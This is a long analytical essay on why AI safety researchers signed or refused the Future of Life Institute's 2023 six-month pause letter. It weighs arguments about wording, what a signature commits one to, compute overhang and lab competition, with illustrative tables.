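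A comment under Zvi's post about the letter provides slightly earlier evidence. The commenter, who had seen the "kitchen side" of the effort, thanked everyone who had signed. They wrote that one of their hopes had been to create common knowledge that a lot of people were afraid of whatever came after GPT-4, "like i am". They also expected the letter to reach 100,000 signatures, far more than any published count. Tallinn very probably wrote the comment, though it doesn't give his name. He had the same inside view of the drafting and expressed the same idea in nearly the same words a few weeks later. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), he again said he had supported the letter to make experts' growing fears known to the world.

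The argument that a signature shows another serious person is worried best explains why people signed a letter they thought was badly flawed. If that is the point of signing, the exact wording matters less. Connor Leahy didn't agree with everything in the letter, according to Zvi, but signed because he considered it a good reality check. Nate Soares likewise signed despite its shortcomings to support a step in the right direction.

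The wording still matters somewhat because it affects what people can infer from a signature. FLI's letter raised propaganda, job losses and the loss of human control in one paragraph, so the list of names didn't show which of these each signer feared. Soares and Tallinn feared extinction, while Bengio was then writing mostly about democracy and the concentration of power. A reader who took every signature as a warning of extinction would have overestimated how many experts were giving one.

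Haste caused part of the trouble. Tallinn admitted that the letter would have been much better with several more weeks of work, but FLI thought speed mattered more. If he was right that the idea came up on 21 March, FLI wrote the text and collected its first thousand or so signatures in little more than a week, rather than over several weeks, as Struckman and Kupiec believed. The size of the response surprised Tallinn, and the tens of thousands of signatures that arrived in the first few days caused technical problems.

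### What early signers said in interviews

Struckman and Kupiec's survey is the best evidence on why people other than the organisers signed. The two MIT students offered each person they emailed a 30-minute interview or, for those too busy to talk, one of two online forms. About one in four of the people they contacted took part. The 37 contributors came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. They read and approved what Struckman and Kupiec wrote about them.

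Most of them hadn't signed to get a pause. Perilli didn't believe anybody who signed really expected one. Some didn't even want one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought FLI was asking for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons, but he looked at the other names and decided the letter could have a public impact. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter. Vardi had many objections to the text, but he valued it as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

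Their reasons overlap a good deal with those above. Some, like Reiner, hoped to give developers an excuse to slow down. Others were thinking of regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. Many simply wanted the public to pay attention. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy with that even if the moratorium failed.

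The signatories all believed that AI development was going too fast. They also worried about misinformation, fraud, job losses, the power of a few companies, and the low pay and poor treatment of the people who label training data. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results), talked about the alignment problem. He said a system might achieve exactly the goal its designers wrote down without doing what they wanted.

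Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged that their small sample leaves out people who shared the letter's caution but disliked its solution, which describes many of the safety researchers who declined. The forms also asked people to rate statements from 1 to 5, such as whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen. Ratings from at most 37 people wouldn't have settled much, and the paper's conclusions rest on the interviews and written answers instead.

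Timing may also have affected the answers. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May 2023, after a month had passed with no sign of a pause, so some signers may have remembered being more sceptical in March than they were.

### How far this applies to safety researchers

The survey includes very few safety researchers and was never about them. Struckman and Kupiec thank 27 people by name, one of whom, Yu-Ting Kuo, formerly of Microsoft, hadn't signed the letter. Only Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University who studies value alignment and superintelligence, clearly works on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, though Kwon arguably does too. The rest are mostly computer scientists and other academics in nearby fields.

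The signers also seem to have had low expectations of a pause. Bengio thought signing was worthwhile "even if the hope is slim", and Tegmark said he hadn't expected an immediate pause. Tallinn is the main exception, though he wasn't confident either. These are only three people, all of whom helped produce the letter, but nobody prominent in the safety community seems to have signed believing that the labs were about to stop.

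Some people signed despite disagreeing with the letter, often for opposite reasons. Vardi thought it was too apocalyptic and told an interviewer that "doomsday is not upon us". Soares thought that doomsday was a serious possibility and that a six-month pause was far too short.

The finding that most signers didn't share FLI's existential fears almost certainly doesn't apply to safety researchers, many of whom chose their careers because of those fears. The fears also affected which arguments appealed to them. Practice at coordination is a reason to sign for people who expect to need a much longer pause later, but not particularly for a computer scientist who is mainly worried about phishing emails. Nobody quoted in the survey gave this as a reason for signing.

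James Koppel, who had researched programming tools at MIT, was probably the signer in the survey whose views were closest to Soares's. He didn't think any system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop, and argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build one. A six-month pause is a very small request from someone who believes that, but Koppel was pleased that the letter had found some common ground for as many people as possible. He said he would do a lot to convince even one person to take the risks more seriously.

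## Declining because the letter did not say what they believed

Some of the best-known people who refused to sign wanted AI development to slow down but objected to the letter's text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted a slowdown far more than FLI did, thought FLI had understated the danger. Ben Pace and Zvi Mowshowitz thought it had written things they couldn't stand behind. Scott Aaronson was less convinced than any of them that the world needed a pause, but he also doubted that all the signers could mean what the letter said.

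### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky has worked on alignment since 2001, and many people regard him as a founder of the field, according to his TIME author page. In a TIME article published on 29 March 2023, the day the press picked up the letter, he wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed. He had refused to sign because he thought the letter was "understating the seriousness of the situation and asking for too little to solve it".

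Yudkowsky thought FLI had chosen the wrong threshold when it warned that AI was becoming competitive with humans. He was concerned with what would happen once AI became smarter than people, and he thought a lab might cross that line without noticing. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built such a system under anything like current conditions. He wrote that humanity could survive it in principle, but only with careful preparation and scientific insights that nobody yet had.

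Yudkowsky also thought the pause FLI asked for was too short. AI had taken more than 60 years to get from its beginnings to GPT-4, and he guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. Those 30 years would be sixty times the six-month minimum in the letter. Most engineering gets safer as people study past failures, but he didn't think people would survive a failure of superhuman AI to study it.

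He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted governments to shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, with airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary. They would lower the cap over the years, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. He might have made an exception for systems trained only on biology, but would have dropped it if it caused any complications.

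He could have signed the letter and asked for more elsewhere, but he was concerned about its effect on people outside the industry. Friends had told him that when such people first heard about the risk of extinction, they tended to say that maybe we shouldn't build such systems. He found this reaction saner than anything he had heard from the industry in 20 years. Such people, he wrote, deserved to hear how bad things were and "not be told that a six-month moratorium is going to fix it". He seems to have assumed that people judge the size of a danger by the size of the proposed remedy. On that assumption, if leading experts ask for a six-month pause, newcomers will conclude that six months is enough to fix the problem, and each expert who signs makes that conclusion more likely.

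Yudkowsky was a bit unfair to the letter, since FLI hadn't claimed that six months would fix anything. But he was writing about what ordinary readers would take away from it, and "six months" is the easiest part to remember.

Nate Soares agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger and signed anyway. The only explanation Zvi reported in 2023 was that Soares saw the letter as a step in the right direction, but his later actions make his assumptions clearer. Soares also signed FLI's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. In his accompanying note, quoted in *Regardless of X, you can still just sign superintelligence* (2025), he objected to both conditions, writing that the public shouldn't have a veto over progress and that scientific consensus alone wasn't enough. According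 to Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), Soares would have written a different statement but wanted to avoid "the narcissism of small differences".

Soares seems to treat signing a joint statement as support for its general direction, and his own opinions as something to publish separately. On that view, endorsing a weak demand does little harm, because someone who signs a call for a six-month pause in March can still call for a thirty-year pause in April.

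On the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter worried that the safety community would look bad if the letter failed and they had to come back with nearly the same request and a better policy. Another thought that AI researchers had kept the public uninformed for years and that FLI's phrasing continued the deception. But a commenter who agreed with most of Yudkowsky's article still planned to sign FLI's letter, along with any better one that came along, because this would build momentum and show what people thought.

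Yudkowsky's assumption seems more plausible for readers who see the subject once, in a headline, and Soares's for officials and researchers who will follow the argument for years. The effect of refusing also depends on who refuses. Yudkowsky's refusal came with a long article in a famous magazine, which probably did more for his views than signing would have. If an unknown research assistant had refused for the same reason, the only effect would have been one fewer signature.

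FLI couldn't easily have satisfied Yudkowsky with a stronger letter, either. One commenter under his article objected that nobody had arguments rigorous enough to say that everyone would die without expressing any uncertainty. Many of the people who signed FLI's letter would not have signed one that made that claim.

### Pace on protocols and governments

Ben Pace of LessWrong did not sign FLI's letter because it made too many claims and requests that he wouldn't have made himself. He would have signed a letter that argued only for a six-month pause. He had previously helped make a petition with a single request, *DontDoxScottAlexander.com*, which asked the editors of *The New York Times* not to print a blogger's real name.

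He objected to the passage about safety protocols because he didn't believe any audit or protocol could prove future AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

Pace gave an example of how signing could go wrong. Suppose the letter persuades the labs to pause. They agree on some protocols and announce that any system that follows them is safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Pace says that no such protocols exist. The labs reply that he signed a letter saying they could find them within six months, and ask why he signed it. Pace thought that this would be a fair question, and that the labs would then be entitled to stop trusting what he said in public, just when he needed credibility to object to a bad safety standard.

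Another commenter pointed out that FLI had written "at least 6 months". Somebody who doubted that the protocols existed could therefore honestly sign, because the pause would last until somebody found them, or indefinitely if nobody did. Pace called this a good point and admitted that he had misread the letter.

He may have conceded too much. Because the letter says "at least" six months, the labs can't accuse him of promising protocols by the autumn. But in his example, the labs believe they have found the protocols, and the letter doesn't settle who decides whether they are right. FLI wanted outside experts to audit the protocols, which would help only if those experts could tell whether a system was safe, and Pace's point was that nobody could. The "at least" reading also turns a request for a six-month pause into a request for a possibly permanent one. That would have suited Soares, but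 many other signers hadn't meant to ask for it.

A different commenter suggested that a test of a system's abilities, such as the one the Alignment Research Center ran on GPT-4, could meet FLI's standard even though no test of alignment could yet. If a model is too weak to do serious damage, its goals hardly matter. This answer works for weak models, provided that the testers find everything the model can do, but it fails for models strong enough to be dangerous, which were the ones Pace was worried about. Another commenter agreed that FLI's standard was debatable but thought a pause would be a good time to debate it.

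Pace slept on it and reread the letter, and this time his objections were mostly about governments. FLI had written that decisions about AI must not be left to "unelected tech leaders". Pace thought that tech leaders often had better judgement than elected politicians. He would have liked leaders to be both competent and elected, but he preferred competence if he could have only one.

Pace also disliked the call for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't pause quickly. He thought it was a rather empty threat, since FLI couldn't make a government do anything. If it worked, he expected the result to be worse than the status quo. Governments would get vague but considerable powers over a technology that almost nobody in them understood, and he thought their handling of Covid showed how badly that could go. He thought a worried researcher could, at least in principle, argue with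 the decision-makers at an AI lab, whereas in a large bureaucracy there was often nobody with the power to change course. He said that realistic, concrete accounts of how government involvement could go well might change his mind, but he hadn't seen any, and he still refused to sign.

This is a better reason for refusing than the one about protocols, because it is supported by a careful reading of the letter, which did ask for a government moratorium. Yudkowsky wanted governments to do far more than FLI had proposed, and Pace wanted them to do less, so FLI could hardly have reworded that sentence to get both signatures.

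### Zvi and the undeclared ban

Zvi spent much of *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023) defending the letter against its critics, and he was glad that people were signing it, but he didn't say whether he had signed. In his 2025 post, he wrote that he had declined and that he had been wrong even to welcome the letter.

Zvi complained that FLI had merged two different worries. He put propaganda and job losses under "AI safety", and human extinction and the loss of control under "AI NotKillEveryoneism", a deliberately clumsy name meant to avoid confusion with milder concerns. He took both seriously but thought they required very different approaches. For instance, a government can help people after they lose their jobs to AI, but it can't do anything about extinction after it happens. He was very confident that FLI had merged the two on purpose, because pausing training was the only readily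 available step that would prepare the world for either.

The merger affected what AI companies would have to prove. FLI had written that before building powerful AI, developers should be confident that its effects would be good and its risks manageable. This is a sensible requirement if the only effect considered is extinction, but FLI had just asked about propaganda and jobs as well. Read literally, the sentence would require OpenAI to show before training GPT-5 that the model would be good for society overall, including for employment.

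Zvi thought that no new technology with widespread effects on society could meet that standard, and a condition that no developer can meet amounts to a ban. He compared the standard with the demands of American regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and thought that FLI's burden of proof would be even heavier.

Zvi did not object in principle to banning the next generation of models, and he thought it was reasonable to want a full halt, if not immediately then fairly soon. But he wanted people to say so openly, as Yudkowsky had. Zvi would have written "should not be developed" if he had wanted to say that nobody should build these systems. Anyone who thought that training GPT-5 might kill everyone should make that argument, he wrote, and not hide behind a demand for proof that it wouldn't take people's jobs.

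He rewrote FLI's sentence to separate building a system from releasing it. In his version, developers should build powerful AI only once they are certain that they can contain it and that it poses no existential risk, and should release it only with thorough risk assessments that the public can read. Under this rule, the effect on jobs might delay a product but wouldn't stop a training run.

Zvi's choice of "certain" is strange because it is stricter than FLI's "confident". Nobody in 2023 could be certain of containing a model whose abilities they would discover only after training it, so his wording might also have amounted to a ban, though on narrower grounds. Later in the same post, he relaxed the standard to "acceptably little" existential risk.

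FLI's merger of concerns also did little to win over people who cared mainly about present-day harms. Zvi quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the *Stochastic Parrots* paper FLI had cited, attacking FLI for its longtermism. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan complained that FLI kept invoking speculative risks while ignoring the versions of each problem that were already hurting people. The letter's mention of jobs drew criticism from economists. Zvi agreed with one of them, Adam Ozimek, as far as his argument went, and thought a pause meant mainly to protect jobs would be a terrible idea.

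It is slightly surprising that Zvi didn't sign, because he was impatient with people who wanted every later step spelled out first. He told them that if they would sign only when they agreed with all the future details, "your kind can't coordinate, and won't". The two positions are compatible if he could forgive a letter for leaving out details but not for including a bad standard. He may remember his opposition as firmer than it was. In 2025 he recalled calling the letter "deeply flawed", but in 2023 he wrote that it had "some important flaws" and that no such letter is ever ideal.

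### Aaronson's four questions

Scott Aaronson was spending the year at OpenAI, working on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. He acknowledged that the letter was presumably aimed at OpenAI more than at anyone else, and said he was answering "strictly for myself". He didn't think the call for extreme caution was absurd. He could imagine advanced AI eventually needing the same sorts of safeguards as nuclear weapons, and said a single major tragedy caused by a generative AI model might be enough for him to support a pause.

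He had four questions for the signers before he would join in. He answered them himself on behalf of people who shared Yudkowsky's views, and Zvi then gave his own answers.

| Question to the signers | Answer for Yudkowsky's side | Zvi's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would the same reasoning have paused the printing press, radio, aeroplanes or the internet? | No, because AI could become to humans what humans are to orangutans | No for existential risk, but "kind of, yeah" for the letter's other worries |
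| Why six months, and not six weeks or six years? | Six months is far too short, but better than nothing | Six weeks would achieve nothing, and nobody would agree to six years |
| When would it be safe to resume? | When people understand AI systems so deeply that they can explain mathematically why they won't do anything bad | When many robust checks show that dangerous abilities are nowhere near |
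| Were you ridiculing GPT until last week, and if so, how can it be both stupid and an existential danger? | GPT-4 is extremely impressive, which is why it is terrifying | GPT-4 is impressive, and future advances are worrying |

Aaronson found Yudkowsky's position consistent but disagreed with it. He thought a story that began with training GPT-5 and ended with the death of everyone on Earth still had too many gaps, and he could as easily imagine GPT-5 saving the world from various human stupidities.

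Aaronson was especially confused by signers who mocked both GPT's abilities and the predictions of an AI apocalypse. If GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, he asked, wouldn't a smarter GPT-5 be safer, and shouldn't the labs hurry to build it? One reasonable reply is that people may trust a slightly less stupid model with much more important work, but the letter didn't contain that argument. Aaronson said he would be less confused if such signers argued openly that society should also have slowed down the printing press to prevent Europe's religious wars, and should have trusted governments to manage the delay.

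Zvi's divided answer about earlier technologies shows how combining different worries in one letter weakened FLI's case. Someone who signed for fear of extinction can say that the printing press was never going to replace humanity, but someone who signed because of propaganda has a much harder time answering, since people used the printing press to spread a great deal of it.

Aaronson was baffled by the pause's six-month length until a friend in academic AI, a sceptic about AI doom, told him why he had signed. Researchers had begun writing papers on the safety of ChatGPT, and OpenAI had made their work obsolete within months by releasing GPT-4. The friend didn't want GPT-5 to do the same to the next papers. Aaronson concluded that six months might not save civilisation but was just long enough to get papers into conferences. Zvi found this far too cynical. It is also a little unfair to the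 friend, because safety research on a model that people have stopped using is less useful to everyone, not just the researchers. Zvi's explanation was that six months was long enough to matter and short enough for people to accept, which is close to what Jaan Tallinn said about how the drafters chose the number.

The answers differ most on when to resume. A mathematical explanation of why an AI system is harmless might take decades to find, while Zvi's checks might be ready in a few years. FLI's letter offered a third standard, safety beyond a reasonable doubt. So each signer could have a coherent answer to Aaronson, but the signers as a group had not agreed on how to end the pause they were asking for.

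A LessWrong commenter made a related objection to the letter's central request. The commenter argued that if GPT-5 might be able to replace humanity, OpenAI probably shouldn't train it after six months either, and couldn't see why FLI wanted to stop it if it wouldn't be able to. Tallinn thought nobody could tell beforehand which kind of mind a training run would produce. That is a possible answer to the objection, but FLI didn't put it in the letter.

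### What a signature commits you to

Much of this disagreement was about what signing any letter means. Pace thought signing meant vouching for the sentences in the letter, while Soares and many others signed because they supported its main request on balance.

The best argument for Pace's view is that readers see only the text and the names, so they can't know which sentences Yoshua Bengio would have cut. People give weight to an expert's name because they assume experts don't sign things they believe to be false. Moshe Vardi signed despite disagreeing with almost every line, and signatures like his make that assumption a little less safe. If everyone signed as loosely as Vardi, a list of a thousand experts would show little more than that they were all worried about something.

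One LessWrong commenter argued that someone can support a policy while declining to sign a flawed argument for it, and that insisting on good arguments is itself a way to support the policy.

The fullest case for signing a statement one agrees with on balance came from a LessWrong user called Ishual, in *Making legible that many experts think we are not on track* (2025). Ishual and others had been privately circulating a statement in favour of banning superintelligence, mostly among safety researchers outside the frontier labs. Some who agreed with it still wouldn't sign. Ishual replied that nearly everyone prefers a different wording, so if they all hold out for their own, no statement will get more than a handful of names. Ishual also argued that politicians and the public won't piece together what experts think from forum posts, so they will take the lack of a statement to mean that experts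 aren't worried, and that signers can publish their reservations elsewhere.

At least one commenter who had called FLI's letter rushed and alarmist later decided that it made little sense to take it literally. They thought it did an okay job of showing that a range of people wanted to slow down.

Even Ishual, who advised people to sign flawed statements and publish their caveats, made an exception for statements that said something they thought was false. By that test, Pace was right to refuse, and Zvi probably was too, because both could point to sentences they thought were wrong. Yudkowsky complained mostly about what FLI had left out, which suggests that he should have signed, as Soares did. But Ishual also made an exception for people who were already stating their position so loudly that a signature would add little, and Yudkowsky, who had an article in *TIME* that same day, surely qualifies.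 The test is irrelevant to Aaronson, who wasn't convinced of the letter's main request.

The test is harder to apply to sentences about what should happen. FLI wrote that the protocols "should ensure" safety beyond a reasonable doubt. Pace took this to imply that somebody could write such protocols, which he thought was false. A less strict reader could take it as an aim, which may be unrealistic but can't be false. Two people who agreed about the state of safety research could therefore disagree about whether they could honestly sign.

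FLI partly solved this problem in its 2025 statement by letting signers add up to 600 characters of explanation next to their names. One signer, Tsvi, had hesitated because the wording suggested that building superhuman AI would be fine given enough scientific consensus and public support. In his note, which *Regardless of X* reprints, he explains this and adds that he "technically" agreed with the statement as worded. A note like this would have helped in Pace's example, because anyone who quoted his signature against him would have found his doubts about the protocols beside it. Notes do less to address Yudkowsky's worry, since people who read only the headline won't see them.

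The 2025 statement also drew criticism for its conditions for lifting the ban. Zvi quoted Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said that people should never build superintelligence. Ball objected to the "until proven safe" condition because he couldn't see how existing research could proceed under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he imagined that FLI had added the condition as a compromise to please people like Ball. Zvi doubted that Ball would have stayed silent. But FLI may have had a similar experience in 2023, when it described the protocols that would make it safe to continue and so gave Pace a reason not to sign.

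To avoid such problems, a commenter under Ishual's post suggested asking researchers what they would sign before writing anything. The commenter believed the Center for AI Safety had done this for its one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. FLI, by contrast, had shown most of its signers a finished text. Zvi was happy to sign the one-sentence statement. A signer of the pause letter, commenting under *Statement on AI Extinction* (2023), thought such a simple statement made it easier to build a broad coalition.

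Short statements are easier to agree with partly because they commit people to less. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* (2025) describes its own statement on extinction as an attempt to establish a consensus about risk, and FLI's letter as a call for a specific policy on a clear timetable. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* (2025) points out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, alongside people who wanted to stop them from racing to superintelligence. A policymaker told Ishual that the statement was ambiguous because it didn't make clear that experts wanted international cooperation. Ishual added that one could even read it as a request for more research funding.

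Yudkowsky refused to sign FLI's letter partly because it didn't spell out the full extent of the existential threats. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), thought that the AI company employees behind *Pacing the Frontier* had balanced what their letter said against who would sign it about as well as anyone could, partly by not spelling out the full extent of those threats.

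## Declining because the pause might backfire

Other safety researchers objected to the pause itself. They generally agreed with FLI that AI could become very dangerous, but thought stopping large training runs for six months might make things worse. Steven Byrnes and Jessica Taylor said publicly that they weren't signing. Matthew Barnett and Leopold Aschenbrenner argued against the letter, and Nora Belrose argued against pausing at greater length in September 2023.

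### More research in place of bigger models

Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on the safety of brain-like AI, wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive later rather than sooner. He thought it would be very dangerous and that people were nowhere near ready for it, though they were making slow but steady progress. He said on Twitter, and then in the LessWrong thread about the letter, that he wasn't signing because he expected the pause to make AGI arrive sooner.

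Byrnes thought that progress towards AGI in 2023 depended mostly on research into new ways to build AI. He expected scaling up known techniques to become the main route eventually, but thought it hadn't yet. If labs couldn't train bigger models, their researchers would look for ways to get more ability out of the computing power they could still use. That would move effort from scaling into research, where he least wanted it.

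He admitted that many reasonable people in his field disagreed with his view that research was the bottleneck. He also thought the letter might do some good as practice for later, as a message, or as a way to reduce investment in AI. None of this outweighed the substitution for him, but he didn't judge people who signed.

Zvi's forecast that OpenAI would keep improving its methods during a pause supports the claim that effort would shift to other work, though he wasn't arguing for Byrnes's conclusion. He also expected the company to use the spare computing power for GPT-4. Zvi took this to show that a pause would do the company little harm, but someone with Byrnes's views would see the redirected effort as the whole problem with a pause. FLI wanted labs to do safety research instead, which would have been harmless, but it didn't propose any way to check that they were doing it.

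The effect would probably have been small over six months, because researchers take a while to change projects and those already looking for new ideas would have carried on either way. But a ten-year limit would give the whole field a reason to invent methods that need less computing power.

Byrnes later became more pessimistic about limits on computing power. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argued that some future kind of AI, quite unlike language models, might need frighteningly little computing power to train. He guessed that it would take between zero and 30 person-years of research to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. Sixty people could do 30 person-years of work in six months. He knew this belief was unusual, and contrasted it with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that puts the figure at millions of person-years. If he is right, a regulator who watches only the biggest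 training runs will miss the dangerous project. He also complained that researchers trying to replace language models were borrowing slogans from people who campaigned against language models, and he considered those researchers' work the most dangerous of all.

In his 2023 comment, he advised people worried about extinction to talk more about research and less about deployment. He expected that if an AI killed everyone, it would be one that no company had deliberately released. He preferred talking to AI researchers, who might then help with alignment or at least stop publishing work that brought AGI closer.

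### The wrong target

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, went further than Byrnes. According to Zvi, she thought that work on language models wouldn't lead to AGI and was a distraction that made AGI less likely, even after allowing for the money and attention it brought to the field. In her view, the pause FLI wanted would stop researchers from wasting their time. She also expected regulation to turn out differently from what its supporters wanted.

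Zvi agreed that anyone who believed this shouldn't sign. But he pointed out that Yudkowsky had also doubted that language models were on a path to superintelligence, and had moderated his view after seeing what the models could do.

Taylor's argument requires being fairly confident about which technology could lead to AGI. Suppose someone gives language models a one-in-three chance of leading to it. The pause then slows AGI in one case out of three and frees people for more dangerous work in the other two. It is worth supporting if the good in the first case is more than twice the harm in each of the others. Someone who thinks AGI could kill everyone, and that a six-month pause would shift few researchers to other work, could easily believe that. Taylor could dismiss the possible benefit only because she thought the chance was much lower than one in three.

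### A jump when the pause ends

Barnett divided AI progress into scaling, which uses more computing power, and algorithmic progress, which makes better use of it. FLI wanted to stop scaling but not algorithmic progress, and chips would also keep improving. Labs would therefore end a pause with an overhang, meaning computing power and ideas that they hadn't yet been able to put into a large model, and would then use it all at once.

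He thought this was dangerous because safety researchers learn most easily from gradual progress. If each model is only slightly more powerful than the last, they can test their ideas and fix what goes wrong before the next model arrives. After a big jump, their methods might have to work the first time.

A government could try to avoid the jump by lifting the ban slowly, or by never lifting it. Barnett considered this possible but very risky. A war, for example, might persuade the United States to drop the ban suddenly to build powerful AI quickly. He also worried that the ban would be hard to end, because the longer it lasted, the bigger the jump at the end would be, and the more reason its supporters would have to extend it.

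Barnett also expected less benefit from a pause than the signers did. If alignment were falling far behind, he argued, GPT-4 should have been much worse behaved than GPT-2, but it was better behaved, because OpenAI had put more work into it. He expected companies to care more about safety as their models improved. Someone who thinks good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence about far more capable ones will not find this reassuring, and will be willing to accept a larger overhang to gain time.

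Katja Grace, who had been leaning towards signing, wrote a response that went through much of Barnett's criticism point by point, according to Zvi. It is unclear whether she signed. A few months before the letter, she had argued that people who expect AI to destroy the world soon should think harder about slowing it down. She complained that they had about eighteen reasons for dismissing the idea, and disputed them.

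Zvi also replied to Barnett, saying he thought the overhang was a real problem if labs paused for much longer than six months and then one of them resumed, but not if they paused for only six. He added that the alternative was still a race at full speed.

Here is an example, with made-up but reasonable numbers, of how much the length of the pause matters. Suppose the computing power of the largest training run grows fourfold a year, doubling every six months. Suppose also that GPT-4's run used 1 unit, the pause starts at month 0, and training takes no time. During the pause, labs may or may not keep adding hardware they could use for a large run.

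| Month | No pause | Six-month pause, hardware keeps accumulating | Six-month pause, hardware stops accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1, then 2 as soon as the pause ends | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 18 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 24 | 16 | 16 | 8 |

If hardware keeps accumulating during the pause, the largest training run doubles in size as soon as the six-month pause ends, then returns to its old growth path. The only effect is to delay that one doubling by up to six months. If hardware stops accumulating, there is no jump, and every later model arrives six months late.

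The truth would probably be in between, because much of the fourfold growth comes from companies spending more, and a company that can't train a bigger model has less reason to buy the chips for one. Belrose estimated in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that hardware improvements alone double performance for the price every two and a half years. At that rate, six months adds about 15%. A lab that resumed with 15% more computing power and then grew at the usual rate would be nearly five months behind schedule.

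Better algorithms would add to the jump. If they double what a lab can do with the same chips each year, six months of improvement would add another 41%. The total jump would then be about 2.8-fold if hardware accumulates fully, and 41% if it doesn't accumulate at all.

Even a 2.8-fold jump isn't very large by the standards of the time. Cottier estimates that OpenAI made a roughly eightfold jump with GPT-4, without any pause. Labs don't train a slightly bigger model every week, so progress was never as smooth as the first column of the table.

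Longer pauses look much worse. With the same numbers, a two-year pause produces a sixteenfold jump, and a five-year pause about a thousandfold one. Barnett's example of something companies couldn't normally do in a short time was making their training runs a million times bigger, which would take ten years of accumulated hardware at fourfold growth a year. His argument is a good reason to worry about a ten-year limit on training runs, but not much of a reason to worry about the pause in the letter, unless one expects it to turn into a much longer one.

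### Time for rivals to catch up

Barnett also thought a pause would reduce OpenAI's lead, and that a single leader was safer than several companies close together. A lab that is well ahead can slow down without losing its lead when its models start to look dangerous, whereas a lab with a rival just behind it has a reason to cut corners. He added that algorithmic progress makes powerful models cheaper to train, so smaller firms would find it easier to join the race if the biggest labs had to wait. He thought the pause might let more small competitors into the market, whereas regulation usually keeps them out.

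A LessWrong commenter defended OpenAI in particular, despite disagreeing with some of its decisions, because it acknowledged existential risk and had a safety plan. They thought that Meta, Baidu and the Chinese government had almost no active safety research. They feared that a pause would leave several labs about equally advanced, each with a believable chance of taking the lead.

The Future of Life Institute replied that six months wasn't long enough for others to catch up. It also said nobody wins by developing a powerful AI they can't control. Zvi was not at all confident that OpenAI led in the areas that would matter in the long run, and thought that if a six-month pause could cut into a lead, "the lead wasn't worth much".

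Whether FLI was right depends on the size of the lead. The next table shows where the leader stands after six months, using the same growth rate and assuming that a lab's usable computing power stops growing while the pause restricts it.

| Leader's position at the start | If rivals freeze at their current level | If rivals stop only on reaching GPT-4's level | If rivals ignore the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
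| 3 months ahead | 3 months ahead | Level | 3 months behind |
| 12 months ahead | 12 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 6 months ahead |

FLI proposed the middle case. Labs below GPT-4's level could keep scaling until they reached it, so the leader would lose ground even if every company kept its promise. A lab three months ahead would lose its whole lead halfway through the six-month pause. A lab twelve months ahead would keep half its lead, and it would make no difference whether its rivals cheated, because they couldn't reach the limit in six months.

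If hardware keeps accumulating instead, the leader gets its lead back when the pause ends. A rival that started three months behind and ignored the pause would have the best model for the last three months of it, but the leader could then immediately train a bigger one. The two things Barnett feared, a jump and a smaller lead, therefore partly exclude each other, because the lead shrinks only if labs don't stockpile the hardware that would cause a big jump. The main exception is a lead that comes from experience with very large training runs, which new chips wouldn't preserve.

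Losing half of a twelve-month lead still matters if the leader would later have used those six months to be careful. Zvi pointed out that the objection assumes OpenAI or Google would voluntarily give up some of its lead, at the right time and reasonably often. Anyone who expected OpenAI to keep racing to the end had little reason to protect its lead.

Many people worried more about China than about Google. On the LessWrong thread, one commenter saw no chance that Russia or China would slow down for ethical reasons. Another replied that the Chinese government had selfish reasons to slow down, since it cared more about social stability than about technology and would need time to work out how to censor something like ChatGPT. Others argued about how good Chinese labs were, and one pointed to the large training runs at Tsinghua University.

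Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who had signed, thought Americans were overestimating a rival again. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *FLI open letter* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that the United States had used Germany to justify the atomic bomb and the Soviet Union to justify the hydrogen bomb, though in both cases the other country was nowhere close. He thought American AI companies were probably years ahead of everyone else's. If so, China was much more like the rival in the table's bottom row than the one in the top row.

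None of this applies to a pause that everyone joins and can verify, which is what FLI asked for. Scott Alexander wrote in *Open Thread 427* (2026) that there are good objections to pausing, but that the public debate had mostly got stuck on the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral.

### Crying wolf

Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's alignment team, didn't think a six-month pause would do anything. According to Zvi, Aschenbrenner was worried that calling for one then was crying wolf and would interfere with future alarms. If experts ask the world to stop at GPT-4 and the next few models turn out to be harmless, people may not listen when the experts ask again.

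Aschenbrenner's worry that people might remember the letter as a false alarm applied even if every lab ignored it. The other objections (substitution, overhang and lost leads) mattered only if labs stopped training, which hardly any signers expected. That made his worry more relevant than Barnett's to someone deciding whether to sign in March 2023.

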